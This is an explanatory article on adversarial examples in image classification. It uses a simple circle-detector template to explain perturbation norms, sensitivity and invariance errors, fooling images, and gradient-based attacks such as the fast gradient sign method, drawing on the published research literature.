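# Adversarial examples in image classification, explained with a circle detector

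## What is an adversarial example, and what does an image classifier compute?

An adversarial example is an input someone has made or chosen so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by amounts a person can hardly detect. The network then labelled every altered picture in their main illustration "ostrich".

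Some people study adversarial examples to find out whether an attacker could exploit a system in use. Others treat the errors these examples cause as evidence of what a classifier has learned from its training pictures, and of whether that resembles what people use to recognise things. A simple circle detector is enough to explain most of the subject. It takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels and returns either "circle" or "not a circle".

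### Pictures as points, classifiers as functions

A grey picture is a grid of brightness values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The circle detector's picture has 100 × 100 = 10,000 of these values. Listed in order, they form a vector, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀₀), which is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Every grey picture of that size is a point in this space, though nearly all the points look like television static. Brightening one pixel moves the point along that pixel's axis.

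The classifier is a function on this space. For each possible label it calculates a score, and the label with the highest score wins, as Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, set out for neural networks. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the 10,000 products and adds a constant:

score for "circle" = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

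A second set of weights gives the score for "not a circle". A neural network computes such sums in layers. The first layer computes weighted sums of the pixels and, in a common design, sets the negative results to zero. The next layer does the same to those results with its own weights, and the sums in the last layer are the scores. The points in the space where the two scores are equal make up the decision boundary. A picture that crosses this boundary changes label, however small the change to its pixels.

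A training program sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values and a set of correctly labelled pictures, and measures how badly the current weights do on those pictures with a number called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. To compute it, the program turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, then takes the negative logarithm of the right label's probability. If a picture of a circle scores 2 for "circle" and 0 for "not a circle", the right label has a probability of about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

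### What the loss leaves out

This calculation uses only pixel values and labels, and no term in the loss refers to outlines, roundness or closed curves. For a linear detector, the loss does not even depend on which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the 10,000 pixel positions in the same way in every picture, the pictures look like static to a person. But if we shuffle the weights to match, each weight still multiplies the same pixel value, so every score and every loss stays the same.

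In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran experiments of this sort on full-sized networks, using CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, then shuffled each picture differently, and then replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks still fitted their training sets. The researchers also kept the photographs and replaced the labels with random ones. A network called Inception matched the random labels on 100% of its training pictures, but it labelled only 9.78% of unseen test pictures correctly, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it labelled 85.75% of the test pictures correctly.

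Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why networks work on new pictures, a puzzle that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses. Their result matters for adversarial examples because the same training procedure also lowers the loss on meaningless labels. A circle detector can learn about circles only from regularities in its training pictures, and it can use any regularity that separates the two classes.

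Many image networks do get a few hints about which properties of a picture matter, but none of these hints defines a circle. Many networks compute with small patches of adjacent pixels, so their design favours local patterns. Engineers also often add cropped or brightened copies of the training pictures, which amounts to a hint that cropping and brightness do not matter.

### The size of a change

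The perturbation δ (delta) is the list of amounts added to the pixel values of a picture x, so the altered picture is x + δ. For example, adding δ = (0, −0.3, 0, 0.4) to the four-pixel picture x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) changes two pixels and gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8). Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of its size, called a norm, and three norms are in common use.

- L0 counts the pixels that change. Here it is 2.
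- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, whatever its sign. Here it is 0.4.

The scale of the pixel values affects L2 and L∞, so *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for testing classifiers, first divides by the range of allowed values.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. On the circle detector's 10,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and so does turning a single black pixel white. The first change is a hundred times smaller than the second by L∞, but ten thousand times larger by L0. A person would probably miss the overall brightening but might notice the white speck.

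None of the three distances measures how alike two pictures look, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which builds attacks for all of them, acknowledges this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, the same distance as adding random noise that leaves the goldfinch in place.

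It is hard to define a better distance between images than a norm. Suppose someone had a distance under which every picture of a circle lay closer to all other circles than to anything else, and likewise for every other class. Labelling a new picture would then be trivial, because one could copy the label of the nearest labelled picture. Tramèr and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. For now, researchers use norms.

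### The formal definition

Start with a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly. Choose a norm and a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that still have the right label after an attack within the budget.

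Neither condition involves human judgment. They assume that ε is small enough to guarantee that the true label stays the same. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) makes this requirement exact, but in a mathematical model where the true answer depends on a single direction in the input space, so any change at right angles to that direction leaves the answer the same. No such direction is known for photographs, and the assumption can fail. Tramèr and colleagues took digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and altered them by hand within an L∞ budget of 0.4, the budget of one published defence. In 88% of cases, their human labellers agreed on a different digit.

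Researchers also disagree about how to use the budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that changes the label. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, and that security tests should assume this. The smallest δ is still the right measure of how sensitive the classifier is.

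An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. The two are equivalent for a circle detector with two labels, but they differ greatly for a classifier with a thousand. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that a targeted attack can always be turned into an untargeted one by running it for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original picture, though this is slow.

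Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, which for the circle detector includes every weight. A black-box attacker can submit pictures and see the labels or scores, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the network's layout but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test a classifier against the worst case. Black-box attackers can probe a classifier with repeated queries, or make an adversarial example using their own classifier and rely on transfer, the tendency of such examples to work on other classifiers too. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows that an image classifier's inputs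 are pixels and has a fair idea of what it is for.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

The definition above covers a classifier that changes its label when it shouldn't, but a classifier can also fail to change its label when it should. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that deep networks have both faults, being too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to relevant ones.

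| | Sensitivity error | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | The same object | A different object |
| The classifier's label | Changes | Stays the same |
| Circle detector | A circle with faint changes in its grey values gets "not a circle" | A circle redrawn with corners keeps the label "circle" |

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrate an invariance error on MNIST by changing 20 pixels of a "3" so that people read it as a "5", while overly invariant classifiers still label it "3". Their formal definition also requires that people can label the new picture, which rules out an unreadable smear, and that the change stays within a limit. Without the limit, any ordinary mistake would count. If a classifier labels an unaltered 3 as "8", for example, that 3 could be treated as a heavily altered 8 whose label the classifier kept. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) removes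 the limit and studies large changes that leave the classifier's label the same. A circle detector that returns "circle" for a shape nothing like a circle makes this broader kind of error.

Training that fixes one error can cause the other. Suppose training makes a classifier label every picture within ε of a certain 3 as "3". If a picture of a 5 is also within ε, the classifier will mislabel it as "3".

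### From spam filters to ostriches

Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters. Such a filter adds up weights for the words in an email, much as the linear circle detector adds up weighted pixels. To get past the filter, an attacker misspells words typical of spam and inserts words typical of legitimate mail. The attacker starts with the words of greatest weight, so a few changes are enough and the message stays readable. Vassilev and colleagues trace the history further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

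For a while, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, would be harder to fool than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attempt succeeded for 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli attributed this low rate to the attack having been designed for linear classifiers. Also in 2013, Biggio and other colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers of both handwritten digits and malware by using the classifier's own function to calculate how to change each input.

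Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery while trying, by Biggio and Roli's account, to interpret what a network had learned rather than to evade it. They searched for the smallest changes that would alter the network's label. They used a standard optimisation routine to approximately minimise the L2 norm of the change δ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They report finding such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

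Random noise is far less effective than calculated changes. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Calculated changes with an average size (root mean square) of 0.058 per pixel made it mislabel every training picture, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Many of the altered pictures also misled separately trained networks.

ICLR (2024), a machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. Szegedy and colleagues ended the paper by asking how a network can label new pictures so well when almost every one of them is very close to a picture the network gets wrong. They guessed that these misleading pictures are extremely rare but lie close to nearly every picture, just as rational numbers are rare among the real numbers but lie close to every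 one of them. They said they did not deeply understand how often the misleading pictures occur.

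## Why can a circle detector label a shape that is not a circle?

A classifier that adds up weighted pixels measures how much of a shape falls on the pixels that count towards "circle". It can therefore label a square as a circle if most of the square falls on those pixels, and it can miss a real circle that falls largely outside them. A detector simple enough to check with school geometry makes both mistakes.

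### A template for a disc

Suppose the pictures show white shapes (pixel value 1) on a black background (value 0). In the middle of a 100 by 100 picture, mark out a disc with a radius of 30 pixels. It covers about 2,827 of the 10,000 pixels. Give every pixel inside the disc a weight of +1 and every pixel outside it a weight of −1, then divide the weighted sum by the disc's area:

score = (white pixels inside the disc − white pixels outside it) ÷ 2,827

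A fixed pattern of weights like this is a template. The detector returns "circle" if the score is at least 0.7 and "not a circle" otherwise. A white disc that exactly covers the template scores 1, the highest score possible. An entirely white picture would also score 1 without the negative weights, which lower its score to (2,827 − 7,173) ÷ 2,827 = −1.54.

Now replace the disc with a centred square of the same area. If the disc has radius r, the square has sides of r√π, or 1.772r, which is about 53 pixels here. The middle of each side is 0.886r from the centre, so the disc bulges out past all four sides. Each corner is 1.253r from the centre, so the square sticks out of the disc in four places. The part of a disc that lies beyond a straight line at distance a from its centre has the area

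r² arccos(a/r) − a√(r² − a²).

For a = 0.886r, this area is 0.0711r². The four bulges total 0.284r², or 9.1% of the disc, so the square covers the other 90.9%. Since the two shapes have equal areas, the square's corners also total 9.1% of the disc's area, and they fall on negative weights. The score is 0.909 − 0.091 = 0.82, so the detector labels the square "circle".

Next, take a true disc and move it 15 pixels to the right, half its radius. Two discs of radius r whose centres are a distance d apart share the area

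2r² arccos(d/2r) − (d/2)√(4r² − d²).

When the disc is moved by d = r/2, 2.152r² of it, or 68.5% of its area, still overlaps the detector's positive weights. The other 31.5% falls on negative weights, so the score is 0.685 − 0.315 = 0.37, and the detector labels this perfect circle "not a circle".

| White shape on black | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Disc exactly on the template | 1.00 | circle |
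| Centred square of equal area | 0.82 | circle |
| Centred disc with a radius of 25 pixels | 0.69 | not a circle |
| Centred equilateral triangle of equal area | 0.64 | not a circle |
| Disc moved 15 pixels sideways | 0.37 | not a circle |
| Outline of the disc, 2 pixels thick | 0.13 | not a circle |
| Nothing (an all-black picture) | 0.00 | not a circle |
| Disc moved 18 pixels right and 18 down | −0.05 | not a circle |

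A different threshold would not help. A threshold low enough to accept the disc moved by 15 pixels also accepts the square and the triangle. The threshold must be above 0.82 to reject the square, and it then also rejects a disc moved by only five pixels. Accepting the square is an invariance error in the broad sense, and rejecting the moved disc is a sensitivity error.

### Many pictures, one score

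The template turns 10,000 pixel values into a single score, and very different pictures can get the same score. Suppose someone blackens 254 of the disc's pixels, or 9% of them. The score drops to 0.91 whichever of the roughly 10³⁶⁹ possible sets of pixels they choose. If the pixels form one wedge, the result is a pie with a 32-degree slice missing. If they are scattered, it is a whole disc with black specks. The score depends on how many pixels fail to match the template and not on their arrangement, which determines whether the shape is round.

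The same is true of greyscale pictures. A perturbation δ changes the score by the weighted sum of its pixel changes, so it has no effect on the score when that sum is zero. Setting the sum to zero gives one equation in 10,000 unknowns, so a picture can change in 9,999 independent directions without affecting the score. The score changes fastest in the one remaining direction, and an attacker who wants a small misleading change will calculate that direction.

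*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for linear classifiers in general. How far a small change can move the scores depends on the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a change. How much of a picture can change without affecting the scores depends on which directions the weights cancel out. The two are largely independent, so reducing the first does not necessarily reduce the second.

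### Distance in pixels and likeness to people

For black-and-white pictures, the template's score measures how far a picture is from a perfect disc. If D pixels differ from the disc, counting white pixels outside it and black pixels inside it, the score is 1 − D/2,827. D is the L0 distance from the disc, and √D is the L2 distance.

The square differs from the disc in about 512 pixels, an L2 distance of 22.6. Moving the disc by 15 pixels changes about 1,781 pixels, an L2 distance of 42.2. The L∞ distance is 1 for both, because some pixels change from black to white. So the moved disc is no closer to the original than the square is under any of the three norms. Even an all-black picture, at an L2 distance of 53.2, is closer to the original than the disc moved 18 pixels right and 18 down, at 54.4.

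Photographs have the same problem. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) points out that people hardly notice a small shift or rotation of a photograph, although it can produce a large distance in any of these norms. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) states more generally that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

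*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows an extreme case in which changing a single pixel turns a picture of a 6 into a 5. By Kumar's calculation, the two pictures differ by less than 1% in L2. On a grid three pixels wide and five high, for example, a 5 and a 6 can be identical except for the pixel that closes the lower left side of the loop. Kumar gives a single illustration and no experiment with readers, but one example is enough to show that even an L0 budget of one pixel, the smallest possible, does not guarantee that the true label stays the same.

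Jordan and colleagues use two other measures of likeness. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the values that two pictures produce inside the layers of a network trained on photographs. They report that a large study with human judges supports LPIPS. But LPIPS depends on a trained network, so it may share some of the faults that researchers want to use it to measure.

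Salamati and colleagues used a person's judgment instead of the formula. Their search program generates a batch of altered pictures, a person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the program builds the next batch from those. About ten such choices were enough to find a picture that looked right to the person but got the wrong label. The method also worked on networks whose training had made them resistant to small L∞ changes. It is practical for finding adversarial examples, but it doesn't produce a number that a training program could use in place of a norm.

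### From one template to a trained network

Engineers solved the moved-circle problem long ago. The standard method, described in course slides from Rose-Hulman, a US engineering college, is to calculate the match at every location in the picture and look for a peak above a threshold. If the object's size or rotation may vary, the method tries different sizes and rotations too. A disc moved by 15 pixels then scores 1 at its new position, but the square now scores 0.82 wherever it is in the picture. Trying more positions can't lower the best score, so every shape that was labeled "circle" before still is.

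Convolutional networks, the common design for image classifiers, use the same idea. Girod's Stanford lecture slides, *Template Matching* (2013), include them under that heading. The networks' layers apply small sets of weights at every position and reduce the resolution in between, for example by keeping only the largest result in each neighbourhood. Position still matters, but much less than it does for a single fixed template.

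Unlike the template, a trained network may have a small set of weights that responds to corners and a later layer that subtracts that response from the score for "circle". Whether it learns such weights depends on the training pictures. If the "not a circle" examples include plenty of squares, ignoring corners raises the loss. If they are all thin crosses and empty frames, the disc template already separates the two classes, so training can reach a low loss without weights that detect corners.

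The basic difficulty remains in either case, because a network still reduces many thousands of pixel values to a few scores. We know that the template's highest-scoring picture is a disc, but we have no such guarantee for a trained network.

Skycak's informal blog post *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* examines this problem in a small network for handwritten digits. Skycak multiplied the weights along every path from a pixel to an output and added up the results to estimate which picture would activate that output most. The estimate is approximate because it leaves out any nonlinear steps between the layers. The network labelled real digits correctly, but the estimated pictures looked like static. Skycak's explanation is that training starts from random weights and adjusts them only as far as the digits require. Real digits occupy a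 tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and elsewhere the random starting weights still have a large influence.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for pictures that score very highly. They had hoped the pictures would be recognisable. They used LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, and a version of AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

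The search imitated evolution. The program kept the best picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures at random, altered it at random, and gave the result to the network. If the network gave the new picture a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, the new picture replaced the old one. In one version, the program started from random noise and altered pixel values directly. In the other, it altered a small formula that calculates a pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used them to evolve recognisable pictures on a public website, so the method could draw objects.

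For LeNet, both versions produced pictures that looked nothing like digits, and by 200 generations the median confidence was 99.99%. LeNet has no label for "not a digit" and its ten probabilities must add up to 100%, so it has to label even static as a digit. This does not explain the 99.99%, because the probabilities would also add up to 100% if each digit got 10%.

AlexNet was harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 21.59%, although it reached at least 99% on pictures for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The formula-drawn patterns fooled it much more easily, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to its confidence on real photographs.

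These patterns often contain features of the object named in the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues admit that many of the labels make sense once one knows what they are. Many patterns also repeat the same element. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the confidence usually fell a little, so the extra copies had added to the score. The template works similarly, since each white pixel inside the disc adds to its score whatever the overall shape.

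To explain the high confidence, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier divides the whole space of pictures among its labels, while the training pictures for a label fill only a small part of that label's region. A picture in the region can therefore be far from both the decision boundary and any real example. Adding the misleading pictures to the training set under a label of their own did not solve the problem for LeNet. After 15 rounds of retraining, when such pictures made up a quarter of the training set, the program could still find new ones that got very high confidence.

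After retraining, AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable formula-drawn pictures into the new "misleading" class. It had learned to detect the drawing method, which is easier than learning to recognise a starfish. Both networks are very old, so these percentages are not estimates for current ones.

### Different objects with identical outputs

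Tramèr and colleagues' strict definition of an invariance error requires that people can give the new picture a different label, so the evolved pictures do not qualify. Jacobsen and colleagues produced much closer counterparts to the square in 2018, using a photograph classifier that can run backwards.

An ordinary network discards information about a picture as it computes its scores. The researchers used a network that converts a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, and each list corresponds to exactly one picture. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier uses only these to pick a label. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to turn the combined list into a picture. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network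 gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

Some pictures must share all their scores, since 1,000 numbers cannot determine every pixel. More importantly, the pictures Jacobsen and colleagues found look like ordinary objects of a different class. The network performed about as well as a standard one, mislabelling 29.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18. To rule out its reversible design as the cause, the researchers also tested ResNet152, a larger network without that design, and succeeded in adjusting pictures until their scores approximately matched those of an unrelated photograph. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* reports that practically any example has whole regions of pictures close to it with nearly the same internal values.

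Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Once a network uses some clue that predicts the training labels, the loss is close to zero, and using more clues barely lowers it. They tested this by adding one pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position indicated the digit's class. A standard network trained on these pictures made no errors on them. When the researchers left out the extra pixel at test time, the network mislabelled 73.8% of the digits, although they were still legible.

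They then changed the loss. A second classifier predicts the label from the numbers that the first one ignores, and training penalises the network when the second classifier is right. In their reversible network, this cut the error on digits without the extra pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, so the network still misclassified about one digit in three.

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes a task in which a single fault causes both kinds of error. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a small sphere or on a larger one around it by measuring the point's distance from the centre. The paper uses 500 dimensions and a classifier that leaves ten of them out of the measurement. The fault is easier to picture in three dimensions, with a classifier that leaves out height.

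If a point moves straight up from the small sphere to the large one, its measured distance does not change, so the label stays "small" when it should change. If a point moves along the large sphere towards the top, its measured distance shrinks until the label switches to "small", although the point is still on the large sphere. A tester who tried only one of these attacks would miss the other kind of error. The 500-dimensional version is nearly 100% accurate on ordinary test points, which rarely have much of their length in the ten missing dimensions.

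### Resisting small changes and noticing real ones

If a detector returns "circle" for every picture, no perturbation can change the label. The 2019 paper uses this example to show that resistance to perturbations is not enough, then gives a less trivial one. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most small changes in brightness now have no effect. But someone can add strokes with a brightness just under 0.5, which people see clearly but the first step deletes, so a 1 and a 4 can become identical before the classifier calculates any score.

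Choosing a better budget does not solve the problem. Suppose we want a detector to keep the label "circle" when the disc moves by 15 pixels, so we require the same label for every picture within some L2 distance of the centred disc. That distance, the budget, must be at least 42.2. But the square is only 22.6 away and the triangle 32.1, so the detector must label them circles too. If we cut the budget to below 22.6 to exclude the square, the requirement no longer covers the moved disc. Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that no single budget prevents both errors when a distance measure places some picture of a different object closer to the original than some picture of the same object.

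They also measured the conflict in trained networks, again with MNIST. For each digit, their program searched the training digits of other classes for the closest match, rotating and shifting them slightly. It then changed the original digit towards that match within the budget. Forty people labelled the results, mixed in with unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label. With an L0 attack that changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, 55 of 100 digits succeeded. With an L∞ attack, 21 succeeded at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4.

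The researchers then compared the networks' labels with those people gave to the successful pictures. There were only 21 of these at the budget of 0.3. An ordinary network's labels matched people's on seven of them (33%), while a network trained to resist L∞ changes of that size matched on none. The order was the same for the 55 successful L0 pictures, where the ordinary network matched people's labels on 80% and the five defended networks on 27% to 58%. On unaltered digits, all the networks matched people's labels 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any difference.

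One of the defences came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter the classifier's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 of their program's pictures at that budget, including the unsuccessful ones. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but they matched people's labels for the altered pictures only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the classifier's label stays the same, and for many of these pictures the label should change.

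According to Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier with this fault can do so well on ordinary test digits because standard datasets contain clues that are hard to disturb and predict the label well, but have little to do with what the label means. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST this count is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes in brightness hardly affect it. For digits written with all kinds of pens and at all sizes, it would presumably be a very weak sign. MNIST's digits are centred and tidied up, so the test set has few examples that would expose a classifier that relies on the count.

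All of these measurements used handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict must arise for photographs wherever a small object can disappear within the budget, but that it was not yet visible in 2020 because nobody could train photograph classifiers to resist large changes. They also mention an apparently contrary result. Jacobsen and colleagues had constructed pairs of unlike pictures that get all the same scores from ordinary networks, and other researchers found this harder to do with networks trained to resist small changes. The two findings are compatible, because two pictures can have quite different scores and still get the same label.

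As a partial remedy, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the small L∞ changes, so that the training set contained more of the variation that people ignore. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than a network with no defence.

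## How is a small misleading change to an image calculated?

To find a small change that misleads a classifier, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels in the directions that raise the loss. Training uses almost the same calculation, but keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, concludes in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that anyone who can train a network with this calculation can also use it to attack the network.

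The linear circle detector shows how similar the two calculations are. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. If the weight w₁ rises, the score changes by x₁ times the increase, so training uses the pixel values. If the pixel x₁ rises, the score changes by w₁ times the increase, so an attacker needs the weights. The gradient of the score is the list of its rates of change with respect to each pixel. For a linear detector, this is the list of weights, whatever the picture.

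### Adding up 10,000 small changes

Suppose each of the detector's 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the detector returns "circle" when the score is above 0. A picture of some other shape, drawn in greys well away from black and white, scores −0.5. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, even where the pixel is darkened, because a negative weight times a negative change is positive. The 10,000 changes add 1.0 in total, so the score rises to +0.5 and the label becomes "circle".

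Suppose the attacker instead tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it by 0.01. Each pixel still changes the score by 0.0001, but about half of them lower it. The score typically rises or falls by a total of about 0.01, so it stays close to −0.5. The chance that coin tosses raise it by 0.5 is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴².

Both results follow from the formula for the change in the score, w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, no term can be larger than ε|wᵢ|. Choosing δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) reaches that limit for every pixel at once, so the largest possible rise is

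ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0.

For the coin tosses, δᵢ = εsᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total averages zero, so we measure its typical size by squaring it, averaging, and taking the square root. The square contains a term ε²wᵢ² for each pixel and a term with sᵢsⱼ for each pair of different pixels. The pair terms average zero because the tosses are independent. That leaves a typical size of

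ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.01.

The aligned change is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the random change is about ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The ratio between them is at most √n, which is 100 here, and reaches that limit only if all the weights are the same size. If only 100 of the weights were non-zero, and those were the same size, the ratio would be 10.

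Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and proposed that it also explains the errors of trained networks. They pointed out that adding pixels increases the perturbation's total effect on the score but not its L∞ size.

The attacker in this example changed each pixel by twice as much as needed. Moving every pixel by 0.005 brings the score to the threshold, and anything more crosses it. For L2, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the smallest sufficient change as roughly the size of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, half the L2 size of turning one black pixel white. An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible must change at least 100, because turning a mid-grey pixel fully black or white moves it by only 0.5 and changes the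 score by only 0.005.

The pixels have to be grey in this example because a white pixel cannot get any brighter. The weights also make the attack easier than it would be against the disc template described earlier. That template's absolute weights add up to 10,000 ÷ 2,827 = 3.54, and a perfect disc scores 0.3 above the threshold. To make the disc lose its label, an attacker must change every pixel by 0.085, or about 22 brightness steps, which would leave a visible grey haze. A faint change is enough only when the gap between the score and the threshold is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights.

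### One step along the gradient

In a neural network, the gradient differs from picture to picture. A program calculates it by backpropagation, working out how the loss depends on the final scores, then how those scores depend on the previous layer's results, and so on back to the pixels. One backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Training already uses this procedure to get the gradient for the weights.

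Goodfellow and colleagues based a very cheap attack on it, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the right label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. As Molnar explains in the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples*, the sign is +1 where brightening a pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it raises the loss.

The lecture slides *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jia, 2024) give an example with gradient values of 1.2, −2.8, 0 and 2.3. The attack changes the four inputs by ε, −ε, 0 and ε. The second input affects the loss more than twice as strongly as the first, but both move by the full ε. An L∞ budget limits each input's change separately, so moving the first input by ε doesn't reduce how far the second can move.

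The method assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate as each pixel changes. For a linear detector with two labels, this gives the best possible attack, because the loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong label. In the circle example, it produces the same perturbation we calculated above. If we treat the detector's score as the "circle" score minus the "not a circle" score, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.47 to 0.97. For a targeted attack, the program calculates the loss for the label the attacker wants and moves the pixels the opposite way, to lower that loss.

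Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of a panda, using GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. According to Jia's slides, which round the figures, the network labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence and the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99%. The budget ε was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Given the perturbation alone, the network labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8% confidence, so the attack did not work by blending in a picture that the network would label "gibbon".

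The method also worked on whole test sets. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a simple linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is clearly visible, but MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and people can still read them easily. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR10, a budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

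### Several smaller steps

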